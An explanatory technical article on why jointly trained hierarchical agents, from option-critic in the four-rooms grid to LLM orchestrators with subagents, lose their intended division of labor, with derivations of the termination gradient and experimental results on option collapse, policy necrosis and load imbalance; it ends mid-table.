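# Why jointly trained managers and workers lose their intended division of labor

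## What is a trained hierarchy, and what counts as its collapse?

A hierarchical AI system splits control between levels. A manager decides what should be done, and one or more workers carry it out. In a warehouse robot, the manager might pick the next shelf while a worker steers the wheels. In a research assistant built from language models, the manager might write a list of questions and hand each one to a separate copy of the model. Engineers can set this split by hand, with rules for who does what. In a trained hierarchy, the levels learn their roles from experience, and in end-to-end training, the gradient of a single final objective adjusts every level at once. After such training, the levels often no longer divide the work as the designer intended. The manager may make every small decision, or one worker may take over the whole task. Researchers use several names for such outcomes,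 most often "collapse".

### Learning to cross four rooms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it did instead of from worked examples. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) used a small example, now a standard test, in which a robot moves on a grid divided by walls into four rooms with narrow doorways between them. The robot's cell is the state, and its actions are up, down, left and right. Two times in three the robot moves as intended, and otherwise it moves in one of the other three directions. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no reward for anything else.

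A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with each one shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Sutton and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9. A reward of 1 then adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return if it arrives on the tenth step, and about 0.14 if it arrives on the twentieth. Shorter routes therefore earn higher returns.

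The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the robot follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a cell beside a doorway has a value of 0.40 and stepping through the doorway has an action value of 0.46. The step has an advantage of +0.06, and walking back into the room probably has a negative advantage.

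Policy-gradient methods use these numbers to improve a policy with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. After an action, the algorithm moves the parameters a little in proportion to A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s). The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, so actions that did better than the policy's average become more frequent and the others become rarer. The rule does not refer to rooms or doorways, and it is the same whether the policy is one network or a manager with four workers.

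### Options, and managers that set goals

Sutton and colleagues wanted a robot to be able to choose "go to the east doorway" in the same way that it chooses "left". To do this they used options, each of which has three parts: a set of states where it may start (the initiation set), a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a termination function β that gives the probability that it ends in a given state. For the four rooms, they built eight options by hand, one for each of the two doorways in each room. Each option follows the shortest path to its doorway, with β = 0 inside the room and β = 1 outside.

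The manager in this design is a policy over options. It picks an option, and that option's own policy, called a subpolicy, then moves the robot cell by cell. After each move the option ends with probability β, and when it ends the manager picks again. The manager therefore picks at every step if β is 1 everywhere, and only once if β stays at 0 until the goal. The framework allows both extremes, and in both the system behaves much like a flat agent, one without levels.

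While an option is running, the manager can also compare the value of continuing it with the value of choosing again. The option advantage is the first value minus the second. Sutton and colleagues showed that a robot can improve on its plan by dropping an option as soon as choosing again has the higher value.

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), a manager instead has a single worker at any moment and chooses that worker's task. Dayan and Hinton divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters again, and assigned a manager to every region at every scale. A manager can order a move to the region north, south, east or west, or a search of the current region. It regains control only when the robot's position changes at the manager's own scale.

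Two rules keep the levels separate. Under reward hiding, a worker earns its reward for carrying out its manager's order, even if the order was a mistake, and earns nothing for reaching the manager's goal by disobeying. Under information hiding, the worker does not know what task its manager was given, and the manager sees the maze only in coarse blocks. In a 32-by-32 maze, the system learned more slowly than a flat learner at first and then overtook it. Dayan and Hinton conceded that a worker that knew the larger task could in some cases "bypass its manager with advantage", but giving every worker that knowledge would make each worker's problem as large as the whole problem.

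### Orchestrators and subagents

Teams of language models have the same structure. The manager, called an orchestrator, starts and instructs workers called subagents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such teams, formally defines this setup. At each step the orchestrator observes the state of the whole job and draws an action from its policy. If the action is to create a subagent, the orchestrator also specifies a role, an underlying model, a set of tools and the text of the subtask. That text corresponds to the manager's order in Dayan and Hinton's maze, and the subagent's report back corresponds to the end of an option. Subagents can run in parallel, whereas options control one robot in turn. A person can also read the subagents' orders, because they are written in ordinary sentences.

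Systems differ in whether the orchestrator may do the work itself. Gao and colleagues prevent their orchestrator from calling tools or answering alone, and they hide part of the task from it. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), Moonshot's technical report on an open-source model, describes an orchestrator that can do the work itself. At each stage, it either uses a tool directly or starts a group of subagents, and it must learn during training when each is worthwhile.

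Developers often train language models from outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it. One widely used algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It drew attention through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, rewarded correct answers instead of teaching the model to follow human-selected reasoning. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) defines the advantage of an answer as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The group mean replaces V(s), so no second network has to learn values. If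 all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Otherwise the update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, within a limit on the size of the change. The equations in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) give all the tokens in an answer the same advantage, so a useless remark in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the decisive step.

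The same thing happens on a larger scale when a whole team receives one score. A sound plan then gets the same score as a subagent's blunder, and the Kimi Team point out that a correct final answer does not guarantee that each subagent did its part well. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decision or agent caused a result.

### What designers want from the split

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, collects the reasons for accepting this extra complexity. A hierarchy lets the agent plan in longer steps. When Sutton and colleagues planned a route with single actions, the area with correct values grew by one cell per round of calculation; with the doorway options, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. Skills can also be reused, since a subpolicy that reaches the east doorway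 is still useful after the goal moves. Credit assignment gets easier because a failed trip may be due to one wrong doorway among three choices instead of one wrong move among sixty. A manager that commits to a doorway also explores farther than one that keeps changing direction from cell to cell.

A hierarchy can also make the system easier for people to understand. Klissarov and colleagues contrast the forces at a robot's joints, which are hard to interpret, with a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which an observer can follow and correct. They add that only some hierarchical algorithms produce such interpretable behavior.

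Designers hope the split will bring faster learning, skills for later tasks and decisions that people can read, none of which a reward of 1 at the goal measures directly. The split does not raise the best score an agent could reach in principle. Sutton and colleagues noted that primitive actions can ultimately do just as well as options, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one.

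### Forms of collapse

Training can undo the split in several ways, some of which can occur together.

| Form of collapse | Example |
|---|---|
| Control returns to the manager at every step | The robot's manager picks a new option after each cell. |
| One subpolicy runs for the whole task | A single option steers the robot through every room to the goal. |
| The subpolicies become alike | The manager switches options at each doorway, but any of them would have made the same moves. |
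| The worker ignores its instructions | The manager orders "west", and the worker walks east to where the goal usually is. |
| The manager solves the task itself | An orchestrator that could start ten subagents runs every search on its own. |
| The worker is idle or copies | A subagent asked to check an answer sends the same answer back. |

The literature has no single name for all of these. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) uses "option collapse" for the first two rows, options that end after every action or never end, and describes it as a common problem when a system learns its terminations end to end on a single task. For language-model teams, Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating, and a collapse onto one dominant agent,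 in which nearly all the work goes to a subagent that happens to be slightly better than the rest. Zhang also describes copying in the other direction, where the orchestrator pastes a subagent's summary into its own record, which looks like progress but adds no information. A lazy agent is a team member that contributes almost nothing yet receives the team's reward.

No single measurement detects every form of collapse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has readers plot a histogram of how long options last to catch excessive switching, and the same plot would expose an option that never ends. It would miss subpolicies that have become alike, because handovers at every doorway produce a normal-looking histogram even if they don't change the agent's behavior. To detect this, an engineer has to run different subpolicies from the same cell and compare their moves. Similarly, an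 engineer can test for an ignored instruction by changing it and seeing whether the worker's behavior changes.

### Losing the split and losing performance

A hierarchy collapses when it loses its intended division of labor during training, whether or not its score falls. The Kimi Team does not assume that parallel work is always better, and an orchestrator that answers an easy question alone may be doing what its designers wanted. It has collapsed if it also works alone on the large jobs they gave it subagents for.

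A hierarchy can lose its division of labor and still score well, or keep it and score badly. Two forms of collapse can also affect the score very differently, as they did in one experiment. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained a simulated robot in a four-rooms maze with option-critic, an algorithm that learns the options and the choice between them from the final reward. They varied a setting that discourages options from ending, and ran each value five times. With the setting at zero, options lasted 1.03 steps on average, so the manager was choosing at nearly every move and the division of labor was gone. The shortest route still took 31.4 moves, about as good as any in the experiment, and learning finished sooner than at any other value. At 0.08, options lasted 45 steps on average,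 close to a whole trip. The shortest route grew to 50.4 moves, and the runs used all of the roughly 500,000 training steps allowed.

A flat agent, which also uses one policy for the whole trip, found a route of 29.4 moves in the same maze, so having a single policy does not by itself explain the longer route. However, the flat agent needed far more training than option-critic normally did, and its network was about fifty times as large.

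In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) deliberately removed the division of labor by forcing every option to end after one step, then compared the result with ordinary option-critic over 350 matched training runs. In a version of the four rooms where each move gives a reward of −1, agents with eight options needed an average of 117.4 steps with learned endings and 122.5 with forced ones. With one option, both needed about 963. The two methods did not differ reliably at any number of options. In the version that gives a reward only at the goal, learned endings shortened the trip by 12 to 24 percent with two options but lengthened it by 11 to 37 percent with eight. Losing the division of labor can therefore hurt, help or make no difference, depending on how many options the designer chooses.

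In the reverse case, the split stays intact but performance is poor, and this can be shown without training. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, a planner with only the doorway options could never completely solve the task, because every option led to a doorway. Johnson and Weitzenfeld found a milder version in training. They fixed the handover points by hand at the doorways and the goal, which is where most people would put them. The robot took about 350,000 steps to learn, compared with 164,000 when it learned its own handover points, and its route was 43.4 moves long instead of 32.4. They attribute this to how option-critic explores, which is largely by trying different options in the same place. A robot that can switch only at doorways has fewer chances to do that.

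## Why does maximizing the final reward not keep the levels apart?

In the four rooms, the robot always knows which cell it is in. The best move from a cell does not depend on how the robot got there or which doorway it was heading for a moment earlier, so a list of the best move for each cell gets as high a return as any agent can, with or without levels. The same is true of every Markov decision process (MDP), a task in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. A hierarchy adds a record of which option is running, and in a fully observed task that record cannot raise the best possible return. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, point out that this makes it hard to state precisely what options are good for.

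Many arrangements reach the same maximum return. A manager with four workers could have each worker cross one room, then choose again at the doorway. It could also leave one worker in control all the way to the goal and never run the other three. All four workers could hold identical copies of the best-move list, so that handovers change nothing. Or each worker could make only one move, up, down, left or right, with the manager choosing at every cell. All of these earn the same return as long as the robot makes the best moves, so maximizing return does not favor the one the designer intended. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* uses this indifference argument to explain why options collapse in training on a single task. The task can be solved without options, so the system has too little incentive to learn useful endings.

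The tie holds only when the robot already makes the best moves. Before that point, committing to a skill can reduce reward. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. If a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the rigid skill may fail where a policy that chooses single movements would succeed. Sutton and colleagues similarly found that dropping an option early can improve a plan.

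This argument assumes that the robot can see which room it is in. If it could not, the identity of the running option would act as a memory, and a hierarchy could beat any list of one move per observation. The argument also ignores the time and computation needed to find the best policy, which is where Harb and colleagues look for the value of options.

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) reports that options trained on return tend to vanish in the long run. Indifference alone does not explain this, because a system with nothing to gain from changing its division of labor might just keep it. The trend comes from how training adjusts the termination function.

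### Training every part on the same return

Most earlier methods for finding options first looked for useful subgoals, such as doorways, and then trained a policy to reach each one. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) replaced these two steps with a single learning process. The designer chooses only the number of options. The subpolicies, their termination functions and the manager all learn from the task reward, using values estimated by a component called the critic.

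A subpolicy in option-critic learns almost exactly as a flat policy does. After the robot takes action a in state s under option o, the algorithm moves the subpolicy's parameters in proportion to

Q(s, o, a) ∇ log π(a | s, o),

where Q(s, o, a) is the expected return from taking the action while that option is running. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, in which an option optimizes a reward of its own regardless of the effect on the whole task. In option-critic, an option that happens to be good at reaching the east doorway has no duty to stop there. If it carries on to the goal and gets there just as fast as another option would, it earns just as much.

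Bacon and colleagues first put the goal in the east doorway of the four rooms, then moved it to a random cell in the lower right room after 1,000 episodes (complete trips). Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered from the change faster than two flat learners. Its options were also more likely to end near doorways, although the designers had given it no information about doorways. In Atari video games, however, the termination update tended to shorten the options over time. Bacon and colleagues attributed this to optimizing for return and said it was to be expected, because primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP. To counteract the shortening, they added 0.01 to the option advantage in the update.

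### Deriving the termination gradient

Suppose option o is running and the robot has just arrived in state s′. With probability 1 − β the option continues, and the expected return from there is Q(s′, o). With probability β the option ends and the manager chooses again, which is worth V(s′). The value on arrival is the weighted average of the two:

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′, o)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′, o) V(s′)

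Harb and colleagues rearrange this using the option advantage, A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′):

U(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − β(s′, o) A(s′, o)

If Q and V stayed fixed, raising β slightly would change the value by −A times the increase. Ending more often would lower the value where continuing is better and raise it where choosing again is better.

Q and V do not stay fixed, because the robot will face the same choice between continuing and ending later in the trip. Let ϑ be the adjustable parameters of the termination functions. Differentiating U then gives one term for the present decision and another for later ones:

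∂U(s′, o)/∂ϑ = −A(s′, o) ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ + γ E[∂U(s″, o′)/∂ϑ]

Here s″ is the state after s′, and o′ is the option that takes the robot there. The last term is the same derivative one step later, so the equation can be substituted into itself again and again. The result is a sum over the rest of the trip:

∂U/∂ϑ = −Σ μ(s, o) A(s, o) ∂β(s, o)/∂ϑ

The weight μ(s, o) measures how often the robot arrives in state s with option o running, counting later arrivals for less. The whole formula is the termination gradient, and training follows it uphill, so β rises where the option advantage is negative and falls where it is positive. The formula has no term for how long an option lasts or how much it differs from the others. Training applies Sutton and colleagues' test for dropping an option, but in small steps and with estimated values.

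The derivation assumes that the manager, the subpolicies and the termination functions have separate parameters. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2020) object in *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* that this is never true of deep networks in practice, where these parts share most of their layers. They derived a gradient for the shared case. The termination term is still −A ∂β, apart from a discount factor, so it pushes in the same direction. But the manager's term is now multiplied by β, so a manager whose options almost never end gets almost no training signal. This would make it harder for the system to recover once one option has taken over.

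### An example with two options

Suppose in some cell the east option is worth 0.81 and the north option 0.80. The termination gradient compares each with V, the value of letting the manager choose, which depends on how the manager chooses.

If the manager always picks the better option, V is the higher of the two values, 0.81. If it explores, V is the average of the two values, weighted by how often it picks each option. For example, if it picks the better option 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random, it chooses east 95 percent of the time and north 5 percent, so V = 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.8095.

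| Value of choosing again | Advantage of east | Advantage of north | Effect on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum: 0.81 | 0 | −0.01 | Rises for north, no change for east |
| Average: 0.8095 | +0.0005 | −0.0095 | Rises for north, falls for east |

If an option's advantage is measured against the maximum option value, it can never be positive, so β can only rise or stay where it is. Using the average instead means that training pushes the better option never to stop. This has little to do with the benefits of commitment, because the better option's advantage of +0.0005 is the expected loss from the manager's random choices and shrinks to zero if the manager stops exploring.

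The push to continue is also much weaker than the push to end. In the simplest version of option-critic, β for each cell and option is the sigmoid of one adjustable number, and each arrival changes that number by −αβ(1 − β)A, where α is the learning rate. With the learning rate of 0.25 that Liu and Jing use, a starting β of 0.5 and fixed values, an advantage of −0.01 raises β to 0.9 after about 5,300 arrivals. An advantage of +0.0005 needs about 106,000 arrivals to lower β to 0.1. A small error in the value estimates can easily outweigh so small an advantage.

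The literature uses both definitions. Bacon and colleagues describe V as the expected value over all options, but later in the paper treat it as reflecting the value of the "optimal" option. Liu and Jing use the maximum when they describe their experiments and the manager's expected value in part of their theory. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which applies option-critic to networks made of many specialized subnetworks, compares the current option's value with the expected value of a newly selected one.

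### How the two collapses follow

The maximum leads to constant switching, which *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes as the manager "micro-managing the behaviour". In the example, only the north option is pushed to end. But value estimates change during training, and the critic may at some point estimate east at 0.79 and north at 0.80. The east option then has a negative advantage, and its β rises. When the estimates swing back, its advantage returns to zero, which does not lower β again. Each temporary lead for one option makes the other more likely to end, and these increases accumulate. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives this as part of the reason options shrink to single actions late in training, since another option often looks better for a while, sometimes only because of noise in the estimates. The gradual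 build-up may also help explain why Bacon and colleagues still saw sensible endings near doorways after a fairly short run on a small grid.

Harb and colleagues measured the drift on four Atari games. Without a penalty for ending an option, the average probability of termination quickly rose to 100 percent, so each option lasted a single step. In the maze game Amidar, the manager switched between options all along the agent's path. Such a result does not prove that an algorithm used the maximum, because using the average gives only a weak push to continue, which noise can overwhelm.

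The average can lead to the opposite collapse, in which one option takes over the whole task. Once an option is slightly ahead in a cell, training makes it less likely to end there, so it runs more often. Kamat and Precup (2020) argue in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* that the termination rule suppresses the weaker option before the system has explored it properly, so only the leading option gets updates. They recorded how many steps each of two options was active over 20 runs on simulated robot-control tasks, and under option-critic only one stayed in use. Nothing need stop this because, as in the indifference argument, any option can learn the whole route. The leading option may therefore never reach a state where switching to another would increase the reward.

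Harutyunyan and colleagues trained option-critic on images of the four-rooms environment, with a goal that moved every 20 episodes. Even with a penalty for switching options, some options tended toward never terminating and others toward terminating at every step.

### When a learned ending is the same as always ending

Liu and Jing asked what a termination rule trained on return could contribute at best. They studied the rule that the gradient approaches in the long run, which continues the current option if it is worth strictly more than choosing again and ends it otherwise.

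The first result covers the case where the manager and the termination test use the same value estimates, with V as their maximum. The current option can never be worth more than the best available option, and the proof counts a tie as a reason to end, so the rule ends the current option at every step. The system then makes the same moves and earns the same rewards as one with β fixed at 1. Ending on ties matters little for behavior, because when the current option is the only best one, the manager immediately picks it again.

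In the second result, the manager explores but the termination test does not. Liu and Jing use a bandit problem, in which a single state repeats forever and each choice gives a random reward. The manager explores with UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that adds a bonus to the estimated value of choices it has rarely tried. The termination test uses the same estimates without the bonus.

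A system has two options with two actions each. Both actions of the good option give a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Both actions of the bad option always give 1/2. The system tries each action once, starting with the good option. With probability 1/16, both of the good option's actions give 0. The estimates are then 0 for the good option and 1/2 for the bad one, which is now running.

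The bonus soon leads the manager to propose the good option again. The termination test compares a value of 1/2 for continuing with 0 for the proposed switch, so the bad option keeps running. If the manager proposes the bad option instead, the current option ends and the bad one starts again. Either way, the system never collects the samples that would correct its mistake, and it loses an average of 1/4 per step forever.

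Regret is the total expected reward lost compared with always making the best choice. In this example, the learned rule has a regret of at least (T − 2)/64 over T steps. If every option ends after one step, the manager is free to explore, and the regret is at most about 64 ln T + 2.1. After a million steps, the regret is at least about 15,600 with the learned rule and at most about 886 with one-step options. Restarting the task regularly does not always help. In Liu and Jing's two-step version, the first step always puts the bad option in control, and the same problem returns in every episode.

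This appears to conflict with Sutton and colleagues' proof that dropping an option in favor of a better choice improves the policy. That proof assumes exact values and a manager whose policy stays fixed. Here the values are estimated from a few samples, the manager changes as it learns, and the termination rule affects which samples are collected.

The example shows a worst case, and Liu and Jing stress that the learned rule can also do better. If the good option always gives a reward of 1, the bad one always gives 0, and the good one is already running, the rule never goes back to the bad option, so its total regret stays at 2. A system that always ends its options checks the bad option again at step 11, which raises its regret to 3, and it makes more checks later.

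Option-critic also differs from the model in that its manager usually chooses at random some of the time, and its termination probability β comes from a sigmoid, which can get very close to zero but never reach it. Option-critic can therefore delay exploration for a long time, but the proof that exploration is blocked permanently depends on the idealized rule.

With β fixed at 1, the hierarchy is equivalent to a flat agent whose actions are pairs of an option and a move. Eight options and four moves make 32 such pairs, many of which do the same thing. Liu and Jing use this equivalence to extend to the hierarchy a known guarantee for flat agents, that regret grows roughly with the square root of T. The guarantee requires a particular algorithm that builds a model of the task, so it does not cover option-critic as people normally train it.

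### Forcing every option to end after one step

Liu and Jing tested the theory by comparing learned and forced endings. They used a 13-by-13 map of the four rooms, with the only reward at a goal in the east doorway. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and the manager explored 10 percent of the time. In one of the five movement rules they tried, every move worked as intended. In two, the robot slipped to a random neighboring cell with probability 1/3 or 1/2. In the other two, it jumped to a random cell anywhere on the map with the same probabilities. They did 350 runs for every combination of movement rule and number of options.

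Two other versions were continuous and used small neural networks, with 50 runs per setting. In the first, called Direct, each action moves the robot one unit with a little noise. In the second, called Inertia, each action changes the robot's velocity.

The table gives the percentage difference in average trip length over the last 100 training episodes, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses. A negative number means learned endings gave shorter trips than forced ones.

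| Setting | Two options | Four options | Eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −23.8 (−37.0 to −7.6) | +0.7 (−12.0 to 13.8) | +11.1 (7.6 to 14.2) |
| Slips, 1/3 | −11.6 (−21.3 to −0.8) | −0.9 (−11.3 to 10.1) | +29.9 (22.1 to 36.3) |
| Slips, 1/2 | −18.8 (−26.2 to −10.3) | +4.8 (1.0 to 9.0) | +37.0 (33.7 to 40.7) |
| Random jumps, 1/3 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −10.6) | +1.8 (−4.1 to 7.3) | +29.9 (24.5 to 34.6) |
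| Random jumps, 1/2 | −14.6 (−25.0 to −3.6) | +5.0 (0.3 to 11.2) | +20.6 (17.0 to 24.3) |
| Neural, Direct | +5.3 (0.4 to 11.3) | +0.3 (−21.4 to 28.0) | −29.0 (−59.0 to 20.2) |
| Neural, Inertia | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.3) | +0.2 (−13.1 to 15.9) | +16.4 (−18.2 to 65.0) |

On the grid, learned endings perform better under all five movement rules with two options and worse under all five with eight. With four options, the difference is 5 percent or less. Liu and Jing attribute the reversal to exploration. With two options, the termination rule has little to block, but with eight, the manager has many candidates to try, and blocking them hurts performance.

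The explanation is plausible, but their theorem does not predict the reversal. Its bad case needs only two options, which is where learned endings did best on the grid. The scores also come from training, while the manager was still making some choices at random. If every option ends after one step, the manager can make a random choice at every step, while longer options give it fewer chances to do so. Some of the advantage with two options may therefore come from less random behavior during the measurement. Liu and Jing themselves warn about this confusion in training curves.

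The neural results are inconclusive. The only interval that excludes zero is for Direct with two options, where learned endings were slightly worse, the opposite of the grid result. With eight options, the estimated effects have opposite signs in the two environments, and both intervals are very wide.

The grid experiment with a reward of −1 for every move avoids the problem with training scores. Liu and Jing stopped the training and calculated the exact expected trip length, keeping the manager's 10 percent exploration in both versions. With two options, the expected length was 821.4 steps with learned endings and 822.3 with forced ones. With four options, it was 377.2 and 384.4 steps. Learned and forced endings did not differ reliably. Because this experiment changed both the reward and the method of measurement, it cannot show which change made the earlier reversal disappear.

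Extra options helped even when none could last longer than a step. The chance of reaching the goal within 1,000 steps rose from about 4 percent with one option to about 96 percent with eight, in both versions. Temporal commitment cannot explain that improvement, and Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in how individual subpolicies are learned, which they call policy necrosis.

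## Why do subpolicies end up idle, alike or stuck?

Policy necrosis can harm a subpolicy even when it is the only one. A more familiar problem requires at least two subpolicies and arises because a subpolicy usually learns only while it is in control. If one does slightly better early in training, the manager picks it more often. The extra experience improves it further, so the manager picks it even more often, while the others barely change. Klissarov and Precup (2021) call this the "rich-get-richer" phenomenon in *Flexible Option Learning* and consider it a likely cause of degenerate options.

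### How a small lead grows

In a hypothetical case, two subpolicies start out reaching the goal on 42 and 40 percent of attempts. Each attempt a subpolicy makes closes 5 percent of the gap between its success rate and 100 percent. In every round the manager makes 20 attempts, 19 with whichever subpolicy has the higher success rate and one with the other, the same 95-to-5 split as in the east and north example. The last column shows the results if the manager divides the attempts equally.

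| Round | Leader (19 attempts) | Other (1 attempt) | Equal split (10 attempts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42% | 40% | 42% and 40% |
| 1 | 78% | 43% | 65% and 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 46% | 79% and 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 49% | 88% and 87% |

After three rounds, the lead has grown from 2 points to 48, although both subpolicies learn equally well from each attempt. The final reward doesn't correct this, because if one subpolicy can do the whole job, training only that one is the quickest way to a high score. Averaged over the manager's choices, the lopsided system now succeeds about 94 percent of the time and the evenly trained one about 87 percent.

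Whether a small lead grows can depend on how strongly each choice is reinforced. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, Kiselev (2026) studied a simple model of two competitors, each with a score r. A softmax rule chooses each competitor with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where a lower temperature T favors the higher score more strongly. At each step, the chosen competitor's score rises in proportion to a reinforcement strength a, and both scores decay at a rate γ. If a is at most 2γT, equal shares are stable and a small lead shrinks. If a is larger, equal shares are unstable and a small lead grows.

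With γ and T both set to 1, the threshold is a = 2. Suppose one competitor starts with a 55 percent share, and each update moves the scores by half of their average rate of change. After five updates, the share shrinks to about 51 percent if a = 1, but grows to 80 percent if a = 4 and later settles near 98 percent. Balance is then hard to restore, because the neglected competitor needs an outside boost of more than 1.07 per step, on the same scale as the 4 that the winner gets for being chosen.

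Kiselev designed the model for mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) found that the router tends to settle on the same few experts, because the ones it favors train faster. In a language model with 256 experts, the busiest received 17.8 times the average load. Penalties for unequal use reduced this to 1.14 times and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 39.8 to 35.6. A common penalty today, given in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), is n Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. The penalty is 1 if the router treats all experts equally and n if it sends everything to one. Engineers have to tune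 the penalty's weight, because too little has no effect and too much harms the main task (*Slicing and Dicing*, 2026). They can instead leave the training objective unchanged and adjust a bias on each expert's score, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. Balance helps here partly because the model needs the capacity of many experts. A model with only four experts and about the same computation had a perplexity of 45.0. In the four rooms, by contrast, one subpolicy can learn every route.

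### How a subpolicy gets stuck

The selection loop deprives a subpolicy of experience. In policy necrosis, the subpolicy has experience but has almost stopped learning from it.

In the grid version of option-critic, each option stores a preference w for every move in every cell. A softmax turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(w(s, a)/τ)

After the robot makes move a with advantage A, the preference for that move rises by αA(1 − π(a | s)), where α is the learning rate. The preference for each other move b falls by αAπ(b | s). Liu and Jing kept the original settings, a learning rate of 0.25 and a temperature τ of 0.001. Because the softmax divides preferences by the temperature, these settings multiply the effect of an advantage by 0.25/0.001, or 250.

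Suppose each of the four moves has a probability of 25 percent. The robot tries "left" and gets an advantage of 0.008, which raises "left" by 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002 relative to each other move. Dividing by the temperature of 0.001 gives 2, so "left" becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as each alternative, and its probability rises from 25 to 71 percent. With an advantage of 0.032, "left" would become about 3,000 times as likely as each alternative, and its probability would reach about 99.9 percent after a single update.

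The option's preference for "left" is now unlikely to change. The factor 1 − π for "left" has fallen from 0.75 to about 0.001, so another advantage of the same size would change the preference only about 1/750 as much. A bad result from going left would have an equally small effect. The preferences for the other moves could still change quickly, but the robot tries each of those moves only about once in 3,000 visits. The advantage of going left also shrinks, because the option nearly always goes left, so its value in the cell approaches the value of going left.

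If the only reward is at the goal, the first advantage estimate in a cell comes from a critic that has learned almost nothing, so the move an option settles on there is close to arbitrary. Liu and Jing call an option necrotic in a cell if it has committed to a move that no optimal policy would make there. They see this as an extreme case of a known weakness of softmax policies, which learn slowly once they put nearly all their probability on one action.

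To test the explanation, they trained option-critic for 500 episodes and saved the whole system, including the state of its random number generator. They then continued training from that point in two branches, one of them unchanged. In the other, the robot made a random move 10 percent of the time, which changed the experience it collected but not the learning rule. They switched off the random moves for testing, so any difference had to come from what the options had learned. They used a reward only at the goal, all five movement rules and 350 random seeds.

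One subpolicy could solve the whole task as long as it kept learning. With a single option, the ordinary branch improved only from 318.7 expected steps at the split to 306.7 after another 500 episodes. The exploring branch needed 156.1 steps after ten episodes and 55.4 at the end, and it did better than the ordinary branch on every seed. In the version with a reward of −1 for each move, training with random moves also raised a single option's success rate from 3.7 to 99.9 percent.

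The problem may have causes other than the very low temperature. In the neural Inertia environment, where the temperature was 0.5, a single option still averaged 970 of a possible 1,000 steps. The average fell to 250 when the robot made half its moves at random. It fell to 156 with an entropy bonus, which rewards an option for keeping its choices varied. This evidence is less direct than the grid results because Liu and Jing could not check individual states for necrosis in Inertia, and the scores come from training.

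### Extra options as backups

Necrosis explains why adding options helped even when each could last only one step. Liu and Jing counted the stuck cells in the version with a reward of −1 per move, where any move that shortens the path to the goal is acceptable. A typical option was stuck in about 59 percent of cells whether the system had one option or eight, so adding options did not improve the individual options. But different options got stuck in different cells, so as options were added, it became rare for all of them to be stuck in the same cell.

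The table shows results for the movement rule with random jumps half the time. The middle three columns give percentages of cells, based on the option the manager rates highest.

| Options | All options stuck | Manager picks a stuck option although a usable one exists | Manager picks a usable option | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 0 | 41.0 | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 875.8 |
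| 4 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 51.6 | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 53.4 | 220.5 |

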